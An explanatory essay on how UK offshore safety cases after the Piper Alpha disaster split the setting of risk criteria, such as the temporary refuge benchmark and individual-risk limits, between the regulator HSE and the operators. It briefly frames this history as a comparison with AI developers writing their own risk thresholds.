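# Who set the risk limits in North Sea safety cases after Piper Alpha, and what this shows about AI developers' own frameworks

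## Piper Alpha, safety cases and the measures of risk

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen, that exploded and burned on the night of 6 July 1988. The accident killed 167 men, more than any other offshore oil accident. After a public inquiry under the judge Lord Cullen, the British government rewrote offshore safety law. Since 1993 the company legally responsible for an installation, called the duty holder, has had to write a safety case, a document that argues, with evidence, that the company has the risks of major accidents under control. The duty holder is the operator of a production platform or the owner of a mobile rig. The installation may not operate until the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has accepted the safety case.

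A company needs a standard for how much risk is too much before it can argue that a risk is under control. HSE expected companies to write most of these standards themselves, but supplied the first benchmark for the refuge where people shelter during an accident. This arrangement raises the questions of how similar the companies' criteria became, how hard HSE challenged them, and whether the criteria or the calculations behind them drifted over the years. The same questions now apply to companies that develop advanced AI, several of which write their own risk thresholds.

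### The accident and the refuge

Macleod and Richardson's *Piper Alpha* (2018) traces the disaster to a standby pump from which maintenance workers had removed a safety valve. The workers had almost certainly covered the open pipe with a metal plate without fully tightening it. When the main pump stopped at about 21.45, the night crew, who would not have known that the valve was missing, appear to have started the standby. The inquiry concluded that as little as 30 kg of condensate (a light liquid, mostly propane) probably leaked out in thirty seconds. It exploded at about 22.00. The blast broke an oil line, and burning oil heated the gas pipelines that connected Piper Alpha to other platforms. One burst at about 22.20, releasing some three tonnes of gas a second, and two more had burst by 23.20. The platform's fire pumps were on manual control, and nobody could reach them through the smoke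 and flames.

Of the 226 people on board, most were off duty in the accommodation block. The emergency plans assumed that helicopters would evacuate the platform, but smoke covered the helideck within about a minute of the first explosion, and nobody managed to launch a lifeboat. The 61 survivors escaped to the sea, some by climbing down knotted ropes and some by jumping from as high as 50 metres. Of those who died, 109 died from smoke inhalation. At least 81 men were still sheltering in the main accommodation module when it slid into the sea.

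In *The Role of QRA in Offshore Safety Cases* (1992), Pape, who headed safety analysis in HSE's offshore division, explained what had gone wrong inside the accommodation block. Fumes came in from outside, the heat also drove fumes out of the block's own fabric and fittings, and people were confused about whether to stay. Hansard (1990), the official record of debates in Parliament, shows that the energy secretary, John Wakeham, said in November 1990 that Cullen thought far fewer people might have died in the accommodation if someone had instructed them to escape however they could. Pape made the slightly different point that many of those deaths might not have happened if people had been confident that the block would survive for a certain time and had had protected routes out.

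These two diagnoses are connected, because people in a shelter can't judge when to leave if they don't know how long it will last. The remedy was to give every installation a shelter with a known endurance, which Cullen called a temporary safe refuge and the law shortened to temporary refuge (TR). Pape described it as a system: a central mustering point with command and communications, protected routes to it, and protected routes from it to the helideck and lifeboats. On most platforms the mustering point would be the accommodation block or a hardened part of it. The refuge had to keep people alive while they gathered, worked out what was happening, decided whether to fight the accident or leave, and then left. Whether it could do so became the only thing the new law required every duty holder to calculate.

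### Safety cases, acceptance and ALARP

Offshore law before 1988 was largely prescriptive: it specified equipment and measures, and inspectors checked for them. Macleod and Richardson object that such a system left practices outside the rules unaddressed, and that people grew complacent when they thought inspectors and rules could guarantee safety. Cullen recommended goal-setting regulation, in which the law states the result and the company chooses the means. A prescriptive rule might fix the thickness of a fire wall, while a goal-setting rule would require that people can survive a fire long enough to escape. The company then has to work out how long that is and what kind of wall will do.

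The duty holder sets out this reasoning in its safety case. Under the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992, which HSE says came into force on 31 May 1993 with some transitional arrangements, the duty holder must show that its management system is adequate to comply with the law and that it has arrangements for audit. It must identify every hazard that could cause a major accident. It must also show that it has evaluated the risks and has reduced them, or will reduce them, to the lowest level that is reasonably practicable. None of these duties specifies a numerical limit. HSE's *Marine risk assessment* (2002), which the classification society Det Norske Veritas wrote for the regulator, sets out the duties in full. "Major accident" covers fires, explosions and gas releases that kill or seriously injure someone, major structural damage, helicopter collisions, certain diving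 failures, and any other work accident that kills or seriously injures five or more people.

In law, acceptance of a safety case means only that HSE has notified the duty holder that it is "satisfied with the case for health and safety made out in it". Pape stressed that the *case* has to satisfy HSE, and that acceptance takes no responsibility away from the operator. The case includes the company's own risk criteria, so HSE is accepting an argument in which the company has chosen some of the standards. HSE is not certifying that the installation meets a limit HSE has set.

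British safety law, onshore and offshore, centres on the principle that risk must be reduced to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). An employer must pay for a precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk, so it is not enough to show that the precaution costs a little more than it is worth. What ALARP requires also depends on the installation. A wall that costs little to include in the design of a new platform may be enormously expensive to fit to an old one, so two platforms with quite different levels of risk can both satisfy the law.

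### HSE's three bands of risk

On its own, ALARP would allow a very dangerous operation to continue if every improvement was too expensive. HSE had addressed this problem for the nuclear industry in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*. It published the document in February 1988, five months before Piper Alpha, in response to a recommendation from the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. HSE revised it in 1992 and observed that regulators were increasingly applying its approach to other major industrial hazards, though not always with the same limits.

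The document divides risks into three bands. Above the upper limit, a risk is intolerable, and the company must reduce it or stop, even if the expense would put it out of business. In the middle band, a risk is tolerable only if the company has made it ALARP. Just under the upper limit, the company must keep spending until the cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Further down, it can spend proportionately less, and near the bottom of the band perhaps nothing. In the lowest band, the risk is broadly acceptable, and the regulator need not ask for improvements provided that the company keeps the risk that low. HSE put this level at about 1 in a million a year.

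HSE uses "tolerable" to describe a risk that people live with for the sake of some benefit, while keeping it under review and reducing it further where possible. It deliberately distinguishes this from accepting a risk, which means taking it more or less as it is. The duty holder of a platform just inside the middle band therefore still has to look for reductions.

HSE set the upper limit for workers at a risk of death of around 1 in 1,000 a year, and the limit for members of the public living near a hazardous plant at 1 in 10,000. It based the worker figure on the risks people already accepted at work. Broadly, about 1 in 1,000 was the most that any substantial group of workers in Britain ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as helicopter pilots, divers and demolition workers, ran a higher risk. HSE thought this a reasonable limit for any large category of worker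 over a large part of a working life.

This is a fairly weak basis for a limit. HSE acknowledged one problem, which was that gaps in the statistics made the risks of the most dangerous jobs hard to estimate. Another is that HSE drew the figure from the experience of high-risk groups, and its examples included offshore oil workers, along with miners at the coal face and roofers. The upper limit therefore roughly described the risk that the offshore industry's more exposed workers already ran. It could be used to identify an unusually dangerous platform, but any pressure to do better than the industry's normal record had to come from ALARP or from stricter figures that companies set for themselves.

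HSE also had to decide whose risk the limit applied to. Michael Barnes, who held the inquiry into a proposed nuclear station at Hinkley Point, had suggested a limit of 1 in 5,000 for the *average* worker at a plant. HSE declined to make this a standard of tolerability, because a company could lower the average by counting temporary staff or people who never go near the hazard. Similarly, averaging a drilling crew's risk with that of the cooks on an offshore platform would make the crew's risk look smaller.

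### Calculating the risk

Analysts use quantitative risk assessment (QRA) to produce figures they can compare with such limits. They list possible accidents, estimate how often each would happen and how much harm it would do, and combine the results. The 1992 Regulations required QRA of the risks that fire, explosion, smoke and toxic gas posed to the refuge and the means of evacuation. Pape wrote that, for other hazards, HSE's draft guidance encouraged QRA where reasonably practicable, but that tried and tested engineering standards might sometimes work better.

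The inputs can be very uncertain. HSE's example is flooding on semi-submersible rigs (floating rigs with submerged hulls) in British waters from 1970 to 1997, which covered 918 rig-years. A public accident database held 5 cases, and HSE's confidential database held 11. Analysts found 20 by combining both with what individual inspectors remembered. These counts give 0.0054, 0.012 and 0.022 floodings per rig-year, so an honest analyst with only the public database would have put the frequency at a quarter of the best available figure.

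Three results of QRA matter most here. The worked examples use invented numbers.

**Individual risk** is the chance that one particular worker dies in an accident in a year, also written IRPA (individual risk per annum):

$$\text{IRPA} = \sum_i f_i \times d_i \times t$$

Here $f_i$ is the yearly frequency of accident $i$, $d_i$ is the chance that it kills a given person who is present, and $t$ is the fraction of the year the worker spends on the installation. Suppose only one accident is possible on a platform, with a frequency of 2 in 1,000 a year and a 0.2 chance of killing any given person on board. Someone who spends half the year offshore has an individual risk of 0.002 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.0002, or 2 in 10,000, which is a fifth of HSE's limit for workers. Analysts sometimes quote the risk for a hypothetical person who never leaves, which here would be 4 in 10,000. HSE warns that analysts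 need to state clearly which basis they have used.

**Potential loss of life (PLL)** is the expected number of deaths a year on the whole installation:

$$\text{PLL} = \sum_i f_i \times n_i$$

where $n_i$ is the average number of people that accident $i$ would kill. If the same platform always has 100 people on board, its one accident kills 20 of them on average, and PLL is 0.002 × 20 = 0.04. This works out at one death every 25 years, although what the model actually describes is 20 deaths at once about every 500 years. PLL is useful for judging ALARP. A modification that cut it from 0.04 to 0.03 would prevent 0.2 expected deaths over twenty years, and the company can compare that benefit with the price.

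A company can also lower individual risk without lowering PLL. With two crews of 100, each offshore for half the year, 200 workers each carry a risk of 2 in 10,000, and PLL is 0.04. If the company hired two more crews and everyone spent a quarter of the year offshore, each worker's risk would halve to 1 in 10,000. PLL would still be 0.04, because just as many people would be on board when an accident happened.

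**Temporary refuge impairment frequency (TRIF)** is how often a year the refuge is expected to become unable to protect people for its required time. Smoke or gas may get in, for example, or the structure underneath may collapse. The formula sums each accident's frequency times the chance, $q_i$, that it defeats the refuge:

$$\text{TRIF} = \sum_i f_i \times q_i$$

Take a platform with three possible accidents. A riser is a pipe that carries oil or gas between the seabed and the platform.

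| Accident | Frequency a year | Chance of defeating the refuge | Contribution to TRIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire in the processing area | 4 in 1,000 | 0.05 | 2 in 10,000 |
| Fire from a gas riser | 1 in 1,000 | 0.3 | 3 in 10,000 |
| Burning well blowout | 5 in 10,000 | 0.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| **Total** | | | **6 in 10,000** |

The riser fire is a quarter as frequent as the processing fire but still contributes half of the total. The result also depends on how long the refuge is required to last. If some fires would impair it during the second hour, its TRIF is higher under a two-hour requirement than under a one-hour requirement.

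TRIF does not include the exposure time $t$. HSE's *Temporary Refuge Impairment Frequency (TRIF) for Normally Unattended Installations (NUI)*, guidance on platforms that people visit only occasionally, allows analysts to use exposure time for individual risk but not for TRIF, which they must quote for a full year. Suppose that people are on board the platform in the table for a tenth of the year. Its TRIF is still 6 in 10,000. Multiplying by a tenth would give 6 in 100,000, which is roughly the frequency with which the refuge fails *while someone is there*. That figure is useful, but it is a different quantity, and comparing it with a TRIF limit would make the refuge look ten times better than it is.

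Individual risk and TRIF can therefore give quite different pictures of the same platform. *A Methodology for Concept Risk Assessment of Offshore Developments* (Crawley, Grant and Green, 1995) describes a quick way to estimate both at an early stage of design. The method multiplies the frequency of leaks by the chance of ignition, and then by a ratio for how often such fires impair a refuge of that type. In the paper's examples, a fictitious platform in the style of the late 1970s had a TRIF of 2.3 in 1,000, more than double the initial HSE benchmark of 1 in 1,000. Its individual risk was only 0.9 in 1,000, largely because its evacuation facilities were good enough to get people away after the refuge had failed. A comparable fictitious platform in the style of 1995 had a TRIF almost two thirds lower, at 0.81 in 1,000, but its individual risk was only slightly lower, at 0.83 in 1,000.

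Crawley and colleagues also checked their method against detailed QRAs of ten Shell and BP installations. The estimates were usually within a factor of two, which they found encouraging given the normal error in such work. This comparison was between models, so it cannot show that either set of estimates matches the real frequency of accidents. But a factor of two is a large difference when the estimated risk is 0.81 in 1,000 and the limit is 1 in 1,000. A few different but defensible assumptions could put the same platform above or below the limit.

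## 1988 to 1992: who was to set the acceptance standards

The government set up the public inquiry on 13 July 1988, a week after the accident, according to Hansard. Lord Cullen heard 260 witnesses over 13 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Ukooa Proposes Single Regulatory Entity*. Much of the second half of the inquiry concerned how Britain should regulate offshore safety, which raised the question of acceptance standards. These are results that a company's risk assessment has to meet, such as a maximum frequency of fatal accidents or a time for which the accommodation must withstand a fire.

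British offshore law had not settled who should write these standards, because it had never required the assessments. Occidental, which operated Piper Alpha, had envisaged remote but very dangerous events of the kind that destroyed the platform, but neither Occidental nor the regulator had required anyone to assess them systematically.

### What the inquiry heard

Operators supplied most of the evidence on future regulation. The United Kingdom Offshore Operators Association (UKOOA), the trade body for 36 oil and gas companies, submitted 37 of the 64 papers. Its director-general, Harold Hughes, gave these figures at a workshop in March 1991 (proceedings in *Reliability of Offshore Operations*, ed. Simiu, 1992).

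*Formal Safety Assessment of Offshore Structures* (Jongebloed, Wardenier and Vrouwenvelder, 1992) summarises the main positions, relying largely on chapter 17 of Cullen's report. UKOOA, the operators' industry association, wanted the law to require each operator to carry out a formal safety assessment. Under its proposal, the operator would decide which accidents its platform had to withstand and set the acceptance criteria. The operator would use quantitative methods where appropriate and bring in outside consultants only for specialised work.

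Some companies already worked roughly like this. BP reviewed major projects at six stages, with audit teams looking for unresolved safety problems. Conoco had assessed one project at the concept stage using a method based on Norway's.

The Department of Energy, then the main offshore regulator, had proposed that operators follow written procedures for their assessments, document the results and submit them to independent regulatory review. HSE did not yet regulate offshore safety, but it had run a similar system for hazardous onshore plants since 1984. Operators of those plants had to send HSE a written safety report. Specialists assessed the report, and inspectors then used it to decide what to look at on site. HSE did not formally approve these reports, but many operators said that writing one had led them to change their systems and procedures.

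HSE had also proposed using its three bands of risk to set criteria. Jongebloed and colleagues wrote that people generally accepted this approach in principle but did not necessarily agree on the numbers. Norway's regulator had already set such numbers, although it was about to hand that task to operators. Cox (1990) credited the Norwegian guidelines of 1981 with a major effect on platform design.

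Experts from industry, consultancies and both countries' regulators also gave evidence on QRA. Ian Whewell, who later directed HSE's offshore division, thought this testimony explained why so much emphasis fell on QRA as the primary tool for evaluating risk. He was looking back, in *Quantified Risk Assessment (QRA) the HSE offshore experience*, after years of frustration with how companies had used the method. His explanation is probably partly right, but Cullen also had practical reasons for favouring QRA, which Pape listed. Companies could clearly do it offshore. Many people lived as well as worked on the installations, and the risks were relatively high. Installations were also substantial enough to justify the cost, and they differed from one another less than onshore plants did.

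### Cullen's "one fixed point"

Cullen's report appeared on 12 November 1990 with 106 recommendations, and the government immediately accepted them all. About a third concerned evacuation, escape and rescue. Cullen wanted a safety case for every installation, fixed or mobile, planned or existing, and wanted the regulator to accept or reject each case.

He saw the safety case primarily as a way for a company to assure itself that its operations were safe. Demonstrating this to the regulator came second, though he thought workers and the public could legitimately expect it. On this view it is natural for the company to choose the standards as well. Jongebloed and colleagues reported that operators normally set the acceptance standards for QRA, and that this fitted a technique companies had generally used voluntarily.

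Cullen made an exception for the refuge. He proposed that the regulator specify the minimum time it must last and how often it may fail to last that long. This was meant to provide "at least one fixed point in the regime", in the words of Jongebloed and colleagues.

The regulator had to fix both how often a refuge could fail and how long it had to last, since neither requirement would constrain a company much alone. If the regulator fixed only the frequency, a company could meet it by promising a refuge that lasted ten minutes, since few fires would defeat the refuge that quickly. Fixing only the time would let a company promise two hours of protection without showing how often the protection would fail.

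Cullen also thought the standards should be high enough to produce real improvements in safety, and in particular to reduce the risk of major accidents. In *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*, Barrell cited Cullen's reason, that the standards would be a main source of pressure for improvement. A limit that every platform already meets can identify a future platform that is worse than the rest, but it puts no pressure on existing platforms to improve.

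The recommendation on the refuge required the company to use QRA to show that it met the acceptance standards for the refuge, escape routes, embarkation points and lifeboats. The company also had to show that it had taken "all reasonably practicable steps" to protect the people using them, so meeting the numerical standards would not be enough. Cullen wanted the regulator to interpret the standards flexibly, which could have made them easier to satisfy without this second requirement.

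In March 1991 the energy secretary, John Wakeham, defended the wider arrangement in Parliament (Hansard, 1991). He said that safety had always been the operators' responsibility, and that the regulator's role was to probe their assessments, audit their monitoring and test the results. He argued that detailed rules for every situation would be impossible to write, because installations varied so much, and would get in the way of new technology. His argument works better against rules about equipment than against a limit on how often the refuge may fail, because such a limit leaves the design open.

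UKOOA welcomed the report, and Hughes said that the planned regime matched what the association had recommended to Cullen. He counted 17 Acts of Parliament, 43 sets of regulations and 382 notices and memoranda governing offshore work, and said that operators had been tempted to believe that complying with them all made a platform safe. However, UKOOA had asked for operators to define the acceptance criteria, and Cullen had given the regulator the job of setting those for the refuge.

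This exception was potentially expensive. Oil & Gas Journal's *Industry Embraces Cullen Report Recommendations* reported that UKOOA's members expected to have spent £750 million on safety since Piper Alpha by the end of 1990. The largest future expense would be bringing the accommodation on older platforms up to the standard required of a refuge, and how much this cost would depend partly on how strict the standard was.

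### The 1992 consultation

HSE took over offshore regulation in April 1991 and created an Offshore Safety Division, with Tony Barrell as its chief executive. The division started with about 100 staff, had 226 a year later, and aimed for about 400 by April 1994. In February 1992 the Health and Safety Commission, the body that oversaw HSE, published draft Regulations and guidance for consultation. When the consultation closed on 1 May, HSE had received more than 100 responses from employers' organisations, trade unions, individual operators, contractors, consultants and academics.

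BP had 24 producing installations in British waters, ranging from oil platforms with 200 people on board to small gas platforms that were normally unattended. *One Company's Experience of Formal Safety Assessment & Preparation of Offshore Safety Cases* (Wendes, 1992) sets out the company's objections to the draft guidance. Wendes found the guidance too specific in places to leave much room for interpretation, but not detailed enough to follow systematically. Wendes also worried that standards written for a large platform might not suit a small one, and that concentrating too hard on the refuge might draw effort away from other hazards.

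Wendes's other concern was QRA. BP had planned to rely first on engineering judgement, then on calculations of how severe a fire or explosion would be, and only after that on calculations of risk. It would use QRA mainly to compare possible improvements, and would use it to judge whether a risk was tolerable only in what it hoped would be rare cases. A numerical limit for the refuge upset this order because it left a company with very little choice but to carry out a full QRA. BP concluded it would need four consultancies working in parallel to meet the deadlines. Wendes feared people would forget how many assumptions lay behind the authoritative-looking results, and would increasingly use QRA to judge tolerability, where accuracy is crucial.

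BP also lacked confidence in some of the calculations that the refuge standard would require. Wendes listed several problems that the company did not yet feel able to quantify rigorously: smoke and gas moving into the refuge, other ways the refuge might stop supporting life (such as excessive heat), loss of command, and human factors. Smoke had caused most of the deaths on Piper Alpha. HSE was therefore proposing a limit on a frequency even though an experienced operator doubted that anyone could yet properly calculate some of its main components.

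I think that this was the strongest objection to the benchmark.

 

A small platform could be given a different standard, but changing the limit would not have made the smoke calculations more reliable. According to Jongebloed and colleagues, Shell treated the absolute results of QRA only as guidelines, because they were not very accurate and there was no single way to produce them.

Barrell replied to the industry's comments later in 1992. He agreed that companies should not use QRA mechanically or as a substitute for sound engineering judgement. He also accepted much of the point about small platforms. Cullen's analysis of the refuge had mainly concerned large fixed platforms like Piper Alpha, and HSE had said in the consultation document that it needed to consider how to apply the idea to small, mobile and normally unattended installations. Barrell said each duty holder would decide what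 sort of refuge was appropriate, and HSE would be responsive to a convincing case.

But Barrell did not think this meant there should be no minimum standards, or that everything should be negotiated case by case. He relied on Cullen's argument that tough standards would drive improvement. Negotiation would have weakened that pressure, since a company knows its platform better than the regulator does and can usually find a reason why its circumstances are special.

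Barrell also defended formal acceptance, which the onshore rules did not require. Onshore operators only had to provide certain information, whereas offshore duty holders had to demonstrate that their arrangements were adequate. He thought it would be inconsistent for HSE to demand a demonstration and then not decide whether it had succeeded. Acceptance would also give extra assurance to offshore workers, whose isolation made them exceptionally vulnerable if an accident escalated.

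### HSE's benchmark for the refuge

According to Pape's 1992 paper, HSE expected each safety case to include a policy on QRA, with the company's own criteria for judging the results. HSE did not intend to produce criteria itself, "except initially" for the refuge.

| What needed deciding | Who was to decide it |
|---|---|
| Criteria for individual risk and other general QRA results | The company |
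| How to weigh the cost of a safety measure against its benefit | The company |
| The form the refuge should take | The company, which had to justify it in the safety case |
| How often the refuge may fail | HSE at first: generally less than 1 in 1,000 a year. Companies later |
| How long the refuge must last | HSE at first: at least one hour. The company had to show that an hour was enough or choose a longer time |
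| What conditions inside the refuge count as failure | Not settled: HSE was considering whether to develop guidance |

The two refuge figures form a single benchmark. HSE judged that people would usually need at least an hour to muster, decide what to do and, if necessary, evacuate. A company would need a very stringent justification for using a shorter time. It could argue that it did not need some or all of the refuge only in special cases where it achieved similar safety by other means.

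Pape wanted the calculation to cover two kinds of failure. A refuge might fail in an accident it was designed to withstand, for example because a ventilation intake did not close, or in an accident more severe than its designers had allowed for. Suppose that fires within the design limits happen 5 times in 1,000 years, and that the refuge has a 0.04 chance of failing in each one. These fires would cause 0.005 × 0.04 = 0.0002 failures a year, or 2 in 10,000 years. If more severe accidents cause another 6 failures in 10,000 years, the total is 8, just inside the benchmark. A company that counted only the first kind of failure would report a quarter of the total.

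Pape gave a reason for the hour but not for the figure of 1 in 1,000. The figure matches HSE's upper limit for a worker's individual risk, but it measures something different. If a refuge failed on average once in 1,000 years and everyone inside died, someone who spent half the year offshore would face a risk of 5 in 10,000 a year from this cause alone, which is half the worker limit. Some people would probably escape, so the actual risk would be smaller.

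Whether the benchmark was as tough as Cullen wanted depends on the platform. Crawley and colleagues modelled a late-1970s-style platform, and the owner of one like it would have had to cut its refuge failure frequency by more than half. Across the industry, though, 1 in 1,000 a year looks less strict. Hughes put the number of existing platforms at more than 150. If 150 platforms had all been exactly at the benchmark, one refuge would have failed about every seven years. HSE did not intend owners to stop at the benchmark, because the basic criterion was still ALARP.

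HSE also knew that the calculations were imprecise. It hoped that companies would make pessimistic assumptions when in doubt, and it wanted them to state their assumptions and uncertainties clearly so that it could judge how much weight to give the result. A company had considerable influence over whether it met HSE's number, because it selected the accidents, estimated their frequencies and modelled their effects. There was also no settled definition of the conditions that counted as failure. Cullen's fixed point therefore limited a quantity that different companies could calculate in different ways.

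HSE did not expect even the limit to be permanent. Pape described it as an initial benchmark to "help to set the scene", and expected companies to set their own refuge criteria later. This is hard to reconcile with Barrell's insistence on minimum standards in the same year. HSE may have assumed that companies would eventually choose stricter figures, but Pape did not say so, and he did not say what HSE would do if a company proposed a weaker one.

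For the other criteria, Pape thought the first round of safety cases might reveal a general consensus that it could be useful to develop. HSE was prepared to learn from what companies chose. The risk is that companies might agree on figures they could all meet comfortably. Even with an agreed limit, platforms would not be equally safe, because ALARP requires more risk reduction on some than on others.

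### What became law

The government made the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations in November 1992. The Regulations turned Cullen's central recommendations into legal duties and required the QRA of the refuge and the means of evacuation to be "suitable and sufficient". The maximum frequency of refuge failure was in the guidance accompanying the first edition.

Pape had explained that guidance would not be mandatory under goal-setting regulation, and that it should not prevent a company from using a reasonably practicable alternative. A duty holder whose refuge missed the benchmark was therefore not automatically breaking the law. But duty holders had to prove that they had done everything reasonably practicable, and they could not operate until HSE was satisfied, so they had good reason to treat the figure as a requirement. Whewell later described it as a "maximum", which is firmer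 than Pape's statement that HSE would generally expect a lower frequency. Keeping the figure in guidance also made it easier to change, and HSE later removed it.

BP's experience suggests that the regulator influenced companies even where it had not set a number. Wendes wrote that BP had tried to follow Cullen's priority and produce safety cases mainly for its own use, but had found this difficult. While the rules were still in draft, BP worked out HSE's developing position from direct discussions and contacts through UKOOA, and took account of what it expected HSE to require. Other UKOOA members could also learn HSE's position through the association. They also had little time to develop their own criteria. BP was working to a deadline of November 1993 for submitting its safety cases, a year after the government made the Regulations, and expected HSE to have accepted them by November 1995.

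## 1992 to 2018: the criteria companies wrote and how similar they were

Operators submitted about 250 safety cases in the first two years after the Regulations came into force. HSE expected each one to include the company's own criteria for judging risk, so together they would give a fairly complete picture of what risks offshore companies thought tolerable. But the safety cases were confidential, so Brighton, Feamley and Brearley (1995), in *HSE Assessment of Explosion Risk Analysis in Offshore Safety Cases*, could give only limited detail about what HSE had seen, except where it had already been published. Most remain unpublished, and there is no full survey of their criteria.

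The public evidence consists of conference papers, guides and consultants' reviews. It probably over-represents large companies with work they were happy to show other engineers. It can show which numbers were in common use, but not how many companies used them.

### The published figures

The broadest account is *Risk Criteria* (Lewis, 2007), which covers the oil, gas and petrochemical industries worldwide. Lewis was a director of the risk consultancy Risktec. Two papers give offshore examples. *Extension of Onshore Basis of Safety Philosophy to Performance Standards* (Melville and Dickens, 1995) describes work for an unnamed major UK operator, and *Application of ALARP to the design of the BP Andrew platform* (Tam, Moros and colleagues, 1996) describes the design of a new BP platform. For comparison, the table also includes targets for onshore sites proposed in *Risk tolerability targets;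 misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018) and restated in *Confusion over Risk Criteria* (Nicholls and Smith, 2020).

| Year | Source | What the figure is | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Pape | HSE's initial refuge benchmark | TRIF below 1 in 1,000 a year, endurance of at least one hour |
| 1995 | Crawley and colleagues | TRIF guide in a method that BP and Shell supported | HSE's 1 in 1,000 a year, read as an order of magnitude |
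| 1995 | Melville and Dickens | One operator's test for failure of the refuge's supports | One hour of strong radiant heat, or more than 5 minutes of direct jet flame |
| 1996 | Tam and colleagues | TRIF calculated for BP's Andrew design (a result, not a limit) | Below 4 in 100,000 a year |
| 2007 | Lewis | Upper limit for a worker's individual risk | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| 2007 | Lewis | Typical design targets for individual risk at new facilities | 3 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000 a year |
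| 2007 | Lewis | Typical UK offshore spending to avert one death | About £6 million |
| 2018 | Stanley and colleagues, in Nicholls and Smith | Proposed onshore target for a single type of accident that kills one person | 1 in 10,000 a year at existing sites, 1 in 100,000 at new ones |

None of these figures is an upper limit that a named operator published for itself. The evidence that companies agreed on 1 in 1,000 is mainly Lewis's statement that it was generally accepted internationally. Lewis was a consultant who worked with many companies and was in a good position to know, but the statement is one person's summary.

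Lewis also thought the limit was rather lenient. To reach a risk of 1 in 1,000, someone would have to make 116 hang-gliding flights or 200 scuba dives in a year. Few modern facilities that worked to reduce risk came close to the limit. Companies could therefore agree on it without giving up much, and we can learn little from their agreement about the standards that actually affected their decisions.

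Design targets in Lewis's range were between about three and ten times lower than the upper limit. A design with an individual risk of 2 in 10,000 would therefore meet one company's target and be double another's. Companies set these targets for new facilities, where they could still change the layout fairly cheaply, so the risk on an old platform could be well above its owner's design target and still be below the upper limit. Meeting the target or the limit did not show that the risk was ALARP, although Lewis wrote that people commonly believed it did.

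Companies differed much more over accidents that kill many people at once. Individual risk is a poor guide to these because a platform with 200 people on board can have the same individual risk as one with 20, even though a single explosion could kill ten times as many. Some companies therefore set separate limits on how often an accident may kill at least 10 people, at least 100, and so on. Lewis compared a fairly small sample of international operators' limits and found they varied about as widely as national regulators' limits, which differed by a factor of more than 100. Many operators had no such limit, and Lewis knew of no operator that limited PLL.

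Lewis illustrated how a company might choose a limit for large accidents based on what would threaten its own survival. Suppose managers think the company would be in serious danger if accidents killing 10 or more people happened more than once in 10 years across all its facilities, or accidents killing 100 or more happened more than once in 300 years. If it has 30 facilities and divides the risk equally, the limits for each are one accident of the smaller size in 300 years and one of the larger size in 9,000 years. A company with the same attitude but only three facilities could allow ten times as much risk at each one. This makes some sense for shareholders but very little for workers, whose danger doesn't depend on how many other platforms their employer owns. Lewis added that in practice exceeding the limit might only trigger a review, after which senior managers could decide to go ahead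 anyway.

The sum a company would spend to avert a death looks more uniform. Lewis gave £6 million as the typical figure in the UK offshore industry, and reported that HSE considered this the minimum for cost-benefit analysis there. The calculation is:

$$\text{cost per death averted} = \frac{\text{cost of the measure} - \text{savings in damage and lost production}}{\text{expected deaths averted}}$$

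At £6 million per death averted, a company should accept a net cost of up to £1.2 million for a modification that averts 0.2 expected deaths over its lifetime. If the modification costs £3 million but is expected to save £2 million in damage and lost production, its net cost is £1 million, or £5 million per death averted, so the company should make it.

But Lewis wrote that companies often used bands rather than a sharp cut-off. In Lewis's example, a measure costing $10 million to $100 million per death averted was still worth considering if risk levels were high or it had other benefits, and the cost was grossly disproportionate only above $100 million. So two companies could both cite £6 million and make different decisions about the same fire wall. Consistency took work even within one company. In 1992 BP was still turning the method it had used for subsea isolation valves, which can shut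 off a pipeline at the seabed, into a general guideline for its platforms. According to Wendes, its platform managers had a large degree of autonomy.

### The same limit with different meanings

Companies also had to decide what counted as failure of the refuge, since HSE had not settled this. The operator in Melville and Dickens's paper considered the refuge to have failed if smoke cut visibility to less than about 10 metres, oxygen fell below 17%, carbon dioxide rose above 20,000 parts per million, or the air inside was hotter than 50°C. It had also failed if communications, emergency lighting, control monitoring or emergency power stopped working.

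This definition was broader than Pape's, under which a refuge failed when conditions inside became dangerous to life before people had had enough time to leave. For example, a refuge might become unsurvivable 6 times in 10,000 years and lose its communications, but remain survivable, another 6 times. A company that counted only the first group would report a TRIF of 6 in 10,000 and meet HSE's benchmark, while one that counted both would report 12 in 10,000 for the same refuge and exceed the benchmark.

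Stanley and colleagues found similar problems with risk criteria more generally. In their experience, companies often justified their criteria poorly, sometimes set them incorrectly and often applied them wrongly. One cause was confusion between the risk from a single type of accident and a worker's total risk. Suppose that ten types of accident each give a worker a risk of 5 in 10,000 a year. Each risk is within a limit of 1 in 1,000, but together they come to 5 in 1,000, five times the limit. Their proposed targets allow for this by assuming ten types of accident and allocating each a tenth of the total risk.

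Their evidence comes mainly from onshore chemical sites, so it can't show how common such mistakes were offshore. But HSE found a comparable mistake offshore, where some duty holders or their consultants had multiplied the TRIF of normally unattended platforms by exposure time and still quoted the result as a yearly figure.

Nicholls and Smith also argued that an "obsession" with meeting targets had distracted companies from finding the best ways to reduce risk. If so, a widely shared limit could do some harm even when companies applied it correctly, because a company that had met it might stop looking for improvements.

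### The criteria in two designs

BP's work on its Andrew platform avoided this problem. On an existing platform, a company can compare the cost of an improvement with how much it reduces the current risk. Andrew was a new design with no current level of risk, so BP had to compare possible designs with each other. Its safety specialists joined the engineering team at the contractor Brown & Root and calculated the risks while the layout could still change.

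Tam and colleagues give two examples of how the team did this. In one, it designed the platform to withstand the worst-case event. In the other, it calculated the TRIF for each practicable option and chose the option with the lowest. Some changes reduced both the risk and the cost of the platform, so the team didn't need to put a value on a life to justify them. The final TRIF was below 4 in 100,000 a year, 25 times lower than HSE's benchmark.

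The real margin may have been smaller. The work dealt with explosions and with smoke and gas entering the refuge, but HSE's benchmark also covered other causes, such as the collapse of the supporting structure. The result also depended heavily on the explosion model. Brighton and colleagues cite an earlier paper on Andrew's design in which a simpler model predicted a pressure of 0.5 bar, while one that could represent small pipes and cable trays predicted 3 bar, with a local peak of 6 bar. A company that relied on the simpler model could have reported that the same design was much safer.

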